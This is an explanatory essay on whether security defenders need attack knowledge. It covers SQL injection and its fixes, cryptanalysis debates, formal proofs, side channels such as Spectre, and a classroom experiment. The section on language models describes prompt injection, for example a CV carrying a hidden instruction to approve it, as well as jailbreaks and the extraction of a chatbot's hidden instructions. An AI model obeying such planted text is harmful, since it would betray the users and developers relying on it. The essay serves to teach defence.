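# Do defenders need offensive security knowledge? Conventional systems, AI systems and autonomous attackers

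## What offensive security knowledge is, and what needing it would mean

Offensive security knowledge is knowledge of how people find, build and carry out attacks on computer systems. Criminals and spies have it, and so do many of the people whose work is to stop them. IBM's *What is offensive security?* describes the second group as ethical hackers, who use the tactics of real attackers with the owner's permission and report the weaknesses they find so that the owner can fix them. Some of this knowledge comes from reading, and the rest is hands-on knowledge, which people gain by building or running attacks.

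Security professionals often say that nobody can defend a system without knowing how to attack it. The saying is disputed, and it is loose enough to cover several claims, some of which could be true and others false. Defenders here include the designers who plan a system, the programmers who write it, the testers who look for its faults, the analysts who watch it in use, and the responders who clean up after a break-in. They do different work and may well need to know different things.

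### A login form open to SQL injection

Take a web page with two boxes, one for a name and one for a password. The program behind the page keeps its users' details in a database and queries it in SQL, the standard language for that purpose. A careless programmer might build the query by joining pieces of text. (This version is simplified; a real site would store only a scrambled form of each password.)

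`"SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "' AND password = '" + password + "'"`

The single quotation marks show the database where each value begins and ends. This works for a user called Smith but fails for one called O'Brien, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name, tries to read "Brien" as part of the command, and returns an error. An attacker who sees that error learns that typed text becomes part of the command. The attacker can then type a quotation mark on purpose and follow it with SQL words that change the query. For instance, they can make every row in the table count as a match, so that the program gets a row back and opens the account.

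This is SQL injection, and the flaw that permits it is a vulnerability, something that lets a person make a system do what its owner forbids. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a definition from a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, refers to violating "an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" covers the login form, whose owner probably never wrote down that strangers must not rewrite database commands. The text the attacker types is an exploit, an input or program that uses the vulnerability. One vulnerability usually allows many exploits, because an attacker can phrase the same trick in different ways.

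That variety defeats the obvious repair, which is to filter the input. The programmer could strip out apostrophes, at O'Brien's expense, or reject text that contains suspicious words. CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert to software makers from the US cybersecurity agency and the federal police, describes such filters as brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass. It recommends a parameterised query instead:

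`SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?`

The program sends this command with the question marks in place, and the database works out which table to search and which columns to compare. The program supplies the name and password only after that, so the database compares them with its stored values and never reads them as SQL. O'Brien can log in, and the attacker's text is treated as a name that no user has. OWASP, a web security non-profit, explains in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* that even input full of SQL commands cannot change what such a query is meant to do.

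The form is now secure by construction against this kind of attack, meaning that its design rules out the whole class. IBM claims in its explainer that defensive measures "can only protect against known attack vectors". That is a fair description of the filter, but not of the parameterised query, which works without any list of attacks.

The parameterised query does not, however, stop someone who guesses a password or an employee who copies the database. Defenders decide which of these people to plan for by using a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. For the login form, the attacker might be a stranger on the internet who can type anything into two boxes and wants other people's data. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling*, a consultancy's guide, is built around four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going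 to do about it, and did we do a good job? The guide starts from the system because attackers may be harder to list. But answering "what can go wrong" still requires some knowledge of how attacks work, and much of the disagreement about defenders is over how detailed that knowledge has to be.

Finally, the owner might bring in a red team, people authorised to attack a system to test its defences. According to the *red team* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, the team's job is to demonstrate both the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders (the blue team). A red team that got through the login form would therefore still have to show what works for the defenders.

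### Three levels of knowledge

A person can understand the login form's weakness at three levels. The first is the protective rule that queries should always be parameterised. The second is the mechanism, in which the database reads joined text as one command, so typed characters can change the command's structure. The third is the ability to build the attack, which means finding the vulnerable box, inferring the hidden command from error messages, and writing text that exploits it. Only the second and third levels involve offensive knowledge. A reader can learn the mechanism in a few minutes, and O'Brien's trouble with the form conveys most of it, but building attacks usually takes practice. Someone who insists that defenders must "know how to attack" may mean either level, and the third takes far more effort to learn.

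A programmer who has never heard of SQL injection but always uses parameterised queries will write a login form that is safe from it. CISA and the FBI want manufacturers to build this rule into their development libraries and automatic code checks, which would mean individual programmers hardly need to know even the rule. But OWASP notes that a parameter can stand for a value and not for a table name, column name or sort order, so a programmer who lets visitors choose how to sort a list may still build the query by joining text.

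Django, a web framework that writes SQL for the programmer, had at least two injection flaws of this kind within half a year. In September 2025 Django issued a fix for injection through column aliases, the temporary names that a query gives to columns, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-1312* (2026) records another flaw in the function that sorts results. Both depended on a specially crafted set of names reaching the framework. A programmer who knew only "let the framework write the SQL" had no reason to worry about that, but one who understood how injection works could have asked where the names end up, even without being able to write the exploit.

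Knowing the rule has not eliminated SQL injection. MySQL has offered prepared statements, the feature behind parameterised queries, since 2004. Yet MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranked SQL injection second, up from third the year before. The ranking is based on 39,080 vulnerability records, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). But David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that websites now rarely contain the flaw. Both can be right, since MITRE ranks weaknesses against one another and does not measure what share of websites has them. CISA and the FBI blame the flaw's persistence on developers' inattention. If they are right, more training in attack would help only as far as it made developers pay attention.

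A designer decides what the login page can access. OWASP advises giving the page its own database account, which can read the name and password fields but cannot write anything. A designer can follow this as a rule too, but knowing how the attack works explains the rule, because injected commands run with whatever permissions the page has. Experience of building attacks might also give the designer a better sense of how far an intruder could get from one small foothold, and so of where to spend effort.

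Testers gain more from the deepest level. A tester who knows only the rule can read the code and flag every joined query, or run a scanner that types common SQL injection strings into each box. Such a fixed list of known attacks is a static attack set. A tester who understands the mechanism will also try the places that the scanner's makers forgot. But if the site relies on a home-made filter and the static set fails to get through, the tester has learned only that the filter stops those strings. Finding out how well the filter works requires someone who can build an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed against that particular filter.

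Incident responders start work when it is too late for the protective rule to help. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p exploited SQL injection flaws in a file-transfer product and stole data from its users. The security firm Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). A responder at one of those organisations could install the vendor's patches but not rewrite its code, and had to work out what had been stolen. A responder who understood how the attack worked would have reason to check the web server's record of requests, the database logs and the list of what the product's account could read. Someone able to rebuild the attack could also test the patch by running the attack on a copy of the system. Many responders would leave that test to the vendor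 or a specialist firm, so it matters who needs the knowledge as well as how deep it must be.

### Versions of the claim

The claim that defenders need offensive knowledge can be stronger or weaker. It may mean that the knowledge is necessary, so that nobody defends adequately without it. One sound counterexample would refute that. It may mean only that the knowledge is helpful, so that people who have it tend to defend better than similar people who do not. Establishing that requires comparing the two groups. Or it may mean that the knowledge is sufficient, so that anyone who can attack can also defend. Few people say this outright, but an employer who hires defenders only for their attacking skill assumes it.

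The claim also varies in who must have the knowledge. It could be every defender, or only part of the team, such as a red team or a single tester. It could be the field as a whole, with researchers publishing attacks and everyone else building on the lessons. The knowledge could even be built into a tool. For example, sqlmap, one of the tools IBM lists, automates the exploitation of SQL injection, and a tester can run it without being able to do the same work by hand.

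Writers move easily between these versions. In *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement*, a research agenda for the US National Science Foundation, McDaniel and Koushanfar (2023) write that usable defence is arguably "only achievable by conducting real offense research", which is a claim about what the field needs. They later give a milder warning that without deep understanding of attacks a defence "may be incomplete and less robust", which is closer to a claim that offensive knowledge helps. They also report a huge demand in industry and government for employees with offensive skills, but this concerns individuals and shows what employers want, which may not be what defence requires.

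Their main example is a Google programme called kCTF. CTF stands for capture the flag, a contest in which players break into prepared systems and sometimes defend their own. Google pays outsiders up to $133,337 to break into a platform that mimics its internal set-up, even if they exploit flaws that are already public, because it wants to see techniques that get past modern defences. Its engineers study the winning exploits and strengthen the defences, so the next contestants have to find another way in. This is good evidence that building attacks helps a company and a field, but weak evidence that every engineer who writes defences must be able to write exploits, since on this account Google's engineers learned from exploits that other people had built.

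Other kinds of evidence have a similarly narrow reach:

- A programmer who follows the rule and writes a safe login form disproves necessity for each defender, at least for this flaw. The field may still need attackers, since somebody had to discover that joined queries fail.
- If students who practise attacks go on to write safer code than classmates who had no security lesson, the practice helped them. A lesson on the protective rule might have done as much.
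- A red team's break-in proves that a hole existed. A reviewer searching the code for joined queries might have found the same hole.
- An expert attacker who writes a poor repair counts against sufficiency and leaves the rest of the claim where it was.

### Language models and the attacks that involve them

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A chatbot produces its answer by repeating that prediction. The model works from a single run of text, the prompt, which may contain the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents the question concerns.

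An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it search the web, read email, run programs or change files. Software around the model carries out the action specified in the model's output, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. It repeats these steps until the task is done. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) uses the example of an agent that repairs software based on bug reports, which strangers can file in many projects.

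Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. In that paper's notation, the developer writes a prompt *p*, outside data *d* arrives, and the model *F* computes *F*(*p*‖*d*), where ‖ means joining the strings end to end. The careless login form joined strings in the same way. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later read.

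A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The user is therefore the attacker, whereas in the CV case the user, a recruiter, is the victim. Usage varies, and IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* counts making a chatbot ignore its guardrails as prompt injection. Its example is a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. That case is borderline because the attacker was the user, as in a jailbreak, but the attack worked by overriding the developer's instructions, as in prompt injection.

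An autonomous attacker is an AI agent that plans and carries out the steps of an attack with little or no human direction. A tool like sqlmap automates one technique, whereas an agent can try the login form, read the error message, look for another route and write a new program to exploit it. The target does not have to contain any AI.

### Why prompt injection has no parameterised query

The parameterised query works because SQL has a grammar and the database has a parser, which sorts a command into its parts before anything runs. Natural language has no such grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The paper's table of related flaws gives the parameterised query as the remedy for SQL injection and lists the remedy for prompt injection as "open".

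A developer can put tags around outside text and add a warning that everything between them is data, but the tags and the warning are also text in the prompt and influence the prediction only as other text does. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such measures as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. It is also hard to say which influences to forbid, because a recruiter wants the CV to affect the score in ways that nobody could list in advance. By contrast, a name typed into the login form affects the database's answer in one way that the programmer fixed beforehand, which is that the database compares it with the stored names.

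*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proved that perfect prevention of attacks is impossible in a model that turns all its input, trusted or not, into the same kind of numerical representation and does not enforce a separation between instructions and data. The proof combines three results: such a model cannot reliably recover where a piece of text came from, untrusted text enters the computation that controls the model's behaviour, and training covers a finite number of examples while an attacker can phrase the same instruction in infinitely many ways. The theorem does not rule out making attacks rare, using a different architecture or adding controls outside the model.

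David C favours controls outside the model and would treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider may always manage to misdirect, and whose powers the designer should therefore limit. One such rule, which David C credits to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. A designer can apply this rule without having seen an injection. So the lack of a parameterised query for AI systems does not by itself prove that their defenders must be able to attack them. But a developer who relies on the model itself to resist injection is in the same position as the owner of the home-made filter, and needs someone to attack the model.

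### Defending an AI system and defending against one

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), draft guidance from NIST, separates securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Cuthill said when NIST released the draft that every organisation will have to deal with all three. But they call for different knowledge. The recruiter who protects the CV reader has an AI system to defend, and the attacker may be a job applicant with no technical skill who types one sentence. The owner of the login form may face an autonomous attacker, but the flaw is the same, and the parameterised query stops SQL injection whether an agent or a person attempts it. The threat model changes because an agent may try more sites, more persistently and at less cost than a person would.

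The two problems can occur together, as when an autonomous attacker sends a prompt injection to another company's agent. But skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other. David C has noticed that many security professionals with web application experience misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it works like SQL injection. Their knowledge of SQL injection leads them to expect a complete fix, but prompt injection doesn't have one.

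## Arguments from principle for and against the need

The main argument that defenders must be able to attack comes from cryptography. A secure system must resist every attacker in its threat model, including people cleverer than its designer. A designer who tries to break the system and fails has learned little about whether it is secure, so someone skilled at attacking must try before anyone relies on it. This argument assumes that trying to break a system is the only way to find out whether it is secure, and critics mainly dispute that assumption.

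### The case for the need

Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire*, published in a French military journal in 1883, lists six requirements for an army's cipher. One is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. Kerckhoffs was referring to the tables, code books and machines, which many soldiers would handle and any of them might lose in battle. Only the key stays secret, and it is short enough for correspondents to memorise and can be changed at will. Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the modern version, in which security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should consider everything else public knowledge. They need not publish the method, as Petitcolas points out on his website, but they should design it as if the enemy had a copy.

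Kerckhoffs's principle makes a security claim harder to satisfy, because a designer can no longer assume that attackers have not seen the manual. How long the cipher must resist them is a separate question. Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries held that orders in the field needed to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher had to resist attack for no longer than that. Kerckhoffs replied that a message from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it stays sensitive for much longer. Also, an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later one in the same key.

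Kerckhoffs also tried to explain why French ciphers were poor. He was amazed that scholars recommended systems that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. He attributed their confidence partly to the lack of serious work on codebreaking, and partly to the closure of the government offices that used to open private letters, after which the study of ciphers had declined. German military schools, meanwhile, taught their officers the theory of deciphering. He reports that during the Russo-Turkish war a coded dispatch reached the French war ministry while the official who held the key was away, and a staff officer deciphered it without the key in a few hours. His account is an early statement of the view that a community which stops practising attack loses the ability to judge its own defences, though it is only one man's diagnosis of one army.

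The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier is the usual source for the point about designers who test their own work. In his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) wrote that anyone "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break", and that the hard part is creating one that nobody else can break after years of trying. In *Schneier's Law*, he quotes Charles Babbage making a similar remark in 1864. Schneier stresses the mistake of treating one's own failure to break a cipher as evidence that it is unbreakable. He extends the point to security systems of every kind, and advises asking a confident designer what they have broken.

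A little probability shows how weak the evidence is. Let *q* be the chance that a tester would find a break if there were one to find. Against a sound system the tester always fails, and against an unsound one the tester fails with probability 1 − *q*. A failed attempt therefore multiplies the odds that the system is sound by

1 / (1 − *q*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that one amateur cipher in a hundred is sound. If an amateur with a 5% chance of breaking an unsound cipher (*q* = 0.05) tries and fails, the chance that the cipher is sound stays at about 1%. If a skilled team with *q* = 0.9 tries and fails, the chance rises to about 9%. If three such teams fail, and their attempts are independent, it reaches about 91%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because cryptographers read the same papers and try the same methods. This is why Schneier asks for years of analysis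 by many people. His *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* warns against trusting an algorithm just because it survived a first review.

The same essay describes a client who wanted his own encryption algorithm and called himself a designer, not an analyst. Schneier's firm broke the algorithm in a day and, after the client repaired it, broke the new version in two days. Amateur designs also reach the public. *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (Schneier, 2015) describes OSGP, a protocol for smart electricity grids whose designers used a home-made method of checking that messages were genuine. Outside analysts found the secret key with as few as four queries and about 2²⁵ simple operations, which is very little work for a computer. The protocol derived its encryption key from the same secret, so the attack also exposed the messages' contents.

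Schneier wants the designers themselves to be experienced attackers, which is more than the argument strictly supports. While designing the cipher Twofish, his team spent over 1,000 hours analysing the design, breaking simplified versions and studying modifications. He writes that this would have been impossible if the whole team had not broken other ciphers before. A designer who can break a draft need not wait for someone else to do it, but a designer and an outside analyst could in principle do the same work more slowly by passing drafts back and forth. Schneier also admits that amateurs occasionally design strong ciphers. A cipher can therefore be strong without an expert attacker's help, though that help gives good reason to believe it is strong.

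The argument also does not apply to people who only use a cipher. In 1998 cryptographers were analysing 15 candidates, including Twofish, for a new US encryption standard. A programmer who uses the winning cipher benefits from that analysis without having to repeat it.

McDaniel and Koushanfar's *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0* extends the argument from ciphers to software in general and gives three reasons for funding offensive research. First, attacks lead to better defences, as in Google's kCTF contest. Second, attack research helps software makers assess risk. Researchers now report more bugs than vendors have the resources to fix, and knowing which ones an attacker could actually use lets vendors fix those first. Third, attack research teaches people who build defences which parts of a system are exposed.

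The advice about risk is the most practical of these because it applies even to a vendor who already knows about every bug. The document also attributes the slow progress of security to a shortage of offensive research and recommends equal funding for attack and defence. It provides no data to support that explanation, and its section on offensive security openly advocates for the subject.

### Ranum's case against

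Marcus Ranum's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) is the best-known criticism of this view. Ranum had designed firewalls, which control traffic into and out of a network, and thought security professionals spent too much time on attacks and too little on engineering. Three of the six ideas are directly relevant to whether defenders need offensive knowledge.

Ranum argued against "enumerating badness", or listing everything harmful in order to block it. An antivirus program of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer. He argued that it would be far easier to list the 30 and let nothing else run. He persuaded the owners of a bank's website to accept only requests that matched a complete list of correctly formed web addresses and to divert everything else to a harmless server. A defender who works this way has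 to know the system very well but may know hardly anything about attacks. Ranum had learned this from a firewall he wrote in 1994. The first version searched its logs for known signs of trouble. The second discarded the entries he knew to be uninteresting and reported the rest, which revealed problems he would never have thought to look for.

An attack can get past such a list by arriving inside a permitted request. Any list of legitimate pages would include the login form in the previous section, and attackers enter SQL injection in the same two boxes that customers use. A stricter list that allowed only letters in a name would shut out O'Brien again. Ranum himself says, in a Dailydave mailing list exchange reproduced in a reply by Quest (2005), that a similar rule for a shopping site stopped "everything except targeted attacks". Targeted attacks come from people who study a particular system,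 and a defender would most want advice from someone with the same skill when facing them.

Kyle Quest, a software engineer, also raised a practical difficulty. A company may run an old business application whose network traffic only a couple of long-departed developers ever understood. When its staff switch on a system that blocks everything not on an approved list, many things break, and after several attempts to fix the list they give up. Ranum replied by asking whether his advice was no good because it couldn't cure past mistakes. Neither disputes that listing what to allow is better where possible, but administrators often inherit systems that nobody fully understands and have to defend those too.

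Ranum calls the second idea "penetrate and patch": attack a system, find a hole, fix it, and look for the next. He says this toughens a system by trial and error without improving its design. If it worked, he argues, Internet Explorer would have run out of security bugs, but researchers had been finding two or three a month for ten years. He also knew of networks that intruders broke into continually, even though their owners had paid for many penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). By contrast, the mail programs Postfix and qmail had very few flaws, because their developers had divided them into compartments with limited permissions.

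Errata Security's *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008), a reply from a security consultancy, objects that Ranum's Internet Explorer argument would work only if programmers had stopped writing new code. The author says that ten years of testing nothing but Windows 98 would have exhausted its bugs, but that new products keep introducing flaws. This is a fair answer to Ranum's arithmetic, since the bug count would hold steady if testing worked and new code kept arriving. It would also hold steady if testing did nothing, so the count is weak evidence for either side.

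The reply is stronger on what a good test leads to. A tester who guesses an employee's password should have the employee change it and also recommend a better password policy and regular checks. A tester who gets in through a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, should recommend protections that make such flaws hard to exploit anywhere on the server. Two examples are preventing the computer from running data as if it were a program and putting things at unpredictable places in memory. Google has used kCTF in a similar way, according to *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0*. Its engineers removed access to functions that users did not need and built defences against whole classes of exploit technique. So an attack can improve a design if the owner looks for the general cause, which the owners of the much-tested and much-hacked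 networks Ranum describes presumably did not do.

Schneier's client is a good example of what Ranum had in mind, because he patched a bad cipher after one attack and it was still bad. The two writers agree more than their reputations suggest. Both think that repeated patching cannot fix a design by someone who does not know what a good one looks like. They differ on how to acquire that knowledge, with Schneier recommending years of breaking things and Ranum recommending learning to engineer.

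Ranum's favourite programs came from programmers who also did offensive security work, so they do not settle the matter in his favour. Wietse Venema, who wrote Postfix, had earlier co-written SATAN, a tool that searches networks for weaknesses an intruder could use. Daniel J. Bernstein, who wrote qmail, published an attack in 2005 that recovered an encryption key by measuring how long a server took to respond. Two cases are too few to prove that attack skill produced the good designs, and Bernstein's attack came years after qmail. But neither man is an example of a good designer who knew nothing about attacking.

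The consultancy Errata Security also describes meeting programmers who did not believe that anyone could exploit certain memory errors, and it recommends showing them an attack. A reader called dre objected in the comments that this demands too little of programmers, who should have to demonstrate that their program is secure, and that managers should be able to overrule them if they can't. dre's rule seems better where managers know what to demand. Even under Errata Security's approach, programmers only watch the attack, and one person able to carry it out can convince a whole department.

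Ranum rejects the third idea, that hacking is cool. He tells security practitioners not to teach themselves to hack, because exploits and tools "go stale" once everyone has patched the hole. He thinks it is more sensible to learn to design hack-proof systems. In *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, Schneier concedes that any book of codebreaking techniques would be out of date before it was printed. But he concludes that students must practise all the more, by breaking one cipher after another, and asserts that nobody can really understand an attack without implementing it.

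Miessler, another security professional, responds in *Markus Ranum an Idealist to a Fault* that people who learn to hack properly are learning engineering, including how memory is laid out and how traffic crosses a network. The history of SQL injection supports him, because particular exploits have come and gone while the mechanism, which the apostrophe in a name like O'Brien can reveal, is the same as it was in the 1990s. Ranum's objection holds for ready-made exploits, but it fails if he also means the understanding behind them. Still, a student could learn how memory works from a course on operating systems, so Miessler has not established that attacking is the best way to learn it.

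Ranum himself relied on that understanding. In his magazine column *The Network Police Blotter*, Ranum (2000) complained about how many flaws were being published and said that defenders "already know about buffer overruns and how to avoid writing them". They knew this because others had found out what an overrun could do. In 2005 Ranum told the mailing list that a doctor can spend a lifetime fighting viruses without creating a killer virus. This is true of most doctors, but they depend on researchers who study how viruses infect people. Ranum accepted that security research did some good, and much of his anger was about irresponsible publication. In another message to the list (2005), he said that the harm hacking does to society outweighs its usefulness. That might be a reason to restrict who learns to attack, but it would not make the knowledge less useful to a defender who had it.

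### Proof instead of attack

Ranum's "hack-proof" system would be a counterexample to the whole argument for the need if someone could build one and prove that it was secure. A proof can cover every attacker in a threat model without anyone having to attack. The simplest case is a cipher called the one-time pad. The sender writes a message *M* as a string of *n* bits, chooses a key *K* of *n* bits at random, and sends

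*C* = *M* ⊕ *K*,

where ⊕ means flipping each bit of the message wherever the key has a 1. An eavesdropper intercepts the result, *c*. For any message *m* that the sender might have written, exactly one key turns *m* into *c*, and the sender was as likely to pick that key as any other. So

P(*C* = *c* | *M* = *m*) = 2⁻ⁿ for every *m*.

Since this probability is the same for every message, Bayes' rule gives P(*M* = *m* | *C* = *c*) = P(*M* = *m*). The eavesdropper learns nothing about the message except its length. Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949, and it holds whatever the eavesdropper's codebreaking skill or computing power.

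The proof holds only if the sender chooses the key at random, keeps it secret and never reuses it. It covers secrecy but not tampering, so an attacker who flips a bit of *C* in transit flips the same bit of the message. It also applies only to real one-time pads. In 1998 TriStrata was selling a product as a one-time pad, but Schneier reported that it did not use one. The security of every message depended on central servers running Windows NT. Checking Shannon's proof would therefore have taught a customer nothing about the product.

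Software is harder to prove correct than a cipher with a one-line definition. The best-known success is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which parts of memory. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof about its roughly 8,700 lines of C code. The team wrote an abstract specification of everything the kernel may do, then a more detailed version, then the C program. They proved that each later version does only what the previous one permits, and a computer checked every step of the proof.

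This rules out buffer overflows in the C code without any list of exploits, because an overflow would make the kernel do something that the specification does not allow. The proof covers every input, which testing cannot do. Later proofs established that the kernel, when configured correctly, prevents one program from changing or reading another's data without permission. The original proof took about twenty person-years, including the tools. The engineers needed a precise idea of correct behaviour, but they did not need to be able to write an exploit. So not every defender needs to know how to attack in order to prevent the flaws that such a proof covers. Parameterised queries had already shown this for SQL injection, and memory-safe languages do something similar for overflows by preventing programs from reaching outside their own blocks of memory.

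The seL4 proof has conditions too. The original version assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written low-level instructions worked correctly. The team later removed the need to trust the compiler by checking the finished machine code, but any proof about software has to assume something about the machine that runs it. In *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, Schneier (1997) warned that flaws can be anywhere, including in the threat model. A valid proof can still leave out something that an attacker can use.

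### Timing attacks and Spectre

A side-channel attack uses information that a computer leaks while it works, such as how long it takes or how much power it draws. Suppose a door lock checks an entered code one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. Its program is correct, because it accepts the right code and rejects all others. But it takes slightly longer to reject a code whose first letter is right. An attacker who can measure the difference can find the first letter, then the second, and so on. For a code of eight letters, this takes at most 26 × 8 = 208 attempts, whereas guessing the whole code could take 26⁸, or about 209 billion.

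A proof that the lock gives the right answer for every code could be correct and still not rule out a timing attack, because it does not cover how long the lock takes to answer. Paul Kocher published timing attacks on widely used encryption methods in 1996. Two years later, Kelsey, Schneier and two colleagues extended the approach to several more ciphers and to other kinds of leak. Schneier's newsletter announced their paper with the comment that such attacks were very hard to prevent. Until then, cryptographers had mostly modelled a cipher as a mathematical function and assumed that an attacker saw only its inputs and outputs. Their results still held within that model, but it left out the timing and other leaks that attackers could measure.

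The seL4 team knew about timing attacks and deliberately left them out of the proof that programs cannot read one another's data. Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, was less expected. A modern processor saves time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results. Suppose a program checks whether a requested position lies inside a list before reading the item there. The processor may carry out the read before the check has finished, and so fetch a secret from outside the list. It then cancels the read, and the program continues as if the read had never happened. But the cancelled read has changed the cache, a small store of recently used data, and an attacker can work out the secret by timing later reads to see which are fast.

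People verified software using models of a processor that carried out one instruction after another. These models had no cancelled instructions and usually no cache or clock, so a program could pass every check and still leak data on a real machine. *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0* lists the lack of rigorous guarantees from hardware as a severe limit on how secure any system can be, and Spectre illustrates this limit. Researchers have since written models that include predicted execution and have proved some programs safe within them, but those proofs cover only the leaks that the new models describe.

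### Each defender or only the field

Spectre is good evidence that the field needs people who attack. The engineers who designed processors knew that cancelled work left data in the cache, but they generally treated this as a question of speed. The people who saw that it could be used to steal secrets were looking for leaks. Kocher, who had published the timing attacks of 1996, was one of them, and Jann Horn, who hunted for flaws at Google, found the problem independently. In principle a verifier with no experience of attacking could have asked what else the hardware retains, but that question comes more naturally to someone with the security mindset, the habit of asking how something could be made to fail. McDaniel and Koushanfar describe progress in security as a cycle in which people build a model, discover where it fails to match reality, and build a better one. Proofs are part of building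 the model, so somebody still has to look for the places where it doesn't match reality.

This does not mean that every defender needs the same skill. Once Kocher and others had published timing attacks, the lock's programmer needed only a short rule, which is to compare every letter, even after a mistake, so that the time taken does not depend on the code. The programmer can follow that rule, or call a library function that does, without ever having measured a response time. After Spectre, processor and software makers issued updates, and most administrators only had to install them. Ranum wrote in his 2000 column that a vendor's instruction to upgrade was all he needed to know. That is often right for an administrator, provided that the vendor has heard from someone who knows how to attack.

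The people who write the specification decide what counts as a leak, so they need to understand how known attacks work, although they may not need to carry them out. A specification that omits timing gives no protection against timing attacks. The seL4 team knew that timing could leak secrets, so it could warn users that its proof did not cover timing. Without that knowledge, it would have proved the same theorem but given no warning.

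Most systems have no such proof. For a home-made cipher or login form filter, the only evidence of security is that capable people have tried to break it and failed, so the original argument applies in full. Those people may be colleagues, consultants or strangers who publish their results. Schneier would add that the designer should be one of them, since nobody truly understands an attack without having built it. That is a claim about how people learn, so testing it requires evidence about learners.

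## Classroom experiments and programming contests

If building attacks teaches people to defend, students who practise attacking should do better at a defensive task than similar students who practise defending. Martin Mink had taught attack techniques at two German universities since 2003 and thought this teaching worked well. His doctoral thesis comparing ways of teaching security, *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (Mink, 2009), describes his experiment to test this belief.

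### Mink's attack course and defence course

In March 2007 Mink's team ran two three-day courses at RWTH Aachen University, a week apart, one concentrating on defence and the other on attack. More than 100 people applied for at most 48 places. Applicants took a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, and Mink used the results to divide the 42 he accepted into those with little prior knowledge and those with more. He then randomly assigned the members of each group to the two courses, without telling them that they were in an experiment or that the courses differed. Random assignment is the experiment's main strength, because it made good programmers equally likely to end up in either course.

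For each topic, both courses had the same lecture of about half an hour, followed by about an hour of exercises, most of which differed. In the session on Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux, the attack students practised removing the traces of a break-in while the defence students practised finding them. In the session on software, the attack students exploited flaws in programs while the defence students read and corrected source code.

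Mink could not divide every topic like this. He found it hard to devise an attack exercise for firewalls, such as getting round one, so both courses configured a firewall. With web applications he had the opposite problem and could not think of a sensible exercise for the defence course. Both courses therefore attacked WebGoat, an application that OWASP makes vulnerable on purpose so that people can practise on it. (A teacher could instead have the defence students replace joined SQL queries with parameterised ones, and Mink later suggested secure web programming as the defensive exercise.)

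Mink also had trouble separating the two courses because attackers and defenders use many of the same tools. An administrator may run a password cracker to find weak passwords before an intruder does. Mink put such tools in exercises that both courses shared, so the defence students also cracked passwords, tried out a buffer overflow, captured passwords crossing a network and installed a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder's presence. The experiment therefore compared a lot of attack practice with a little. If a little is enough to teach the main lessons, the two courses would produce similar results even if attack practice were valuable.

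### What the students could do afterwards

The courses ended with a practical test in which each student played an administrator who had just taken over a company computer and had to secure it. Mink had planted 12 flaws in it and added 3 configuration tasks, each worth one point. The flaws included a rootkit, an extra account with full control of the machine, and a log directory that any user could alter. One was a harmless file that a detection program would report as a rootkit, which Mink included to test whether students trusted the program blindly.

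| Average score | Defence course | Attack course |
|---|---|---|
| Practical test, all students (out of 15) | 5.70 | 6.11 |
| Practical test, little prior knowledge | 5.45 | 5.41 |
| Practical test, more prior knowledge | 5.96 | 6.82 |
| Knowledge test before the course (out of 41) | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Knowledge test after the course | 25.5 | 28.2 |

On the practical test, students in the attack course scored 0.41 points higher, a gap of less than half of one planted flaw. Mink calculated a p-value of 0.529, meaning that if the courses were equally effective, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about half of such experiments.

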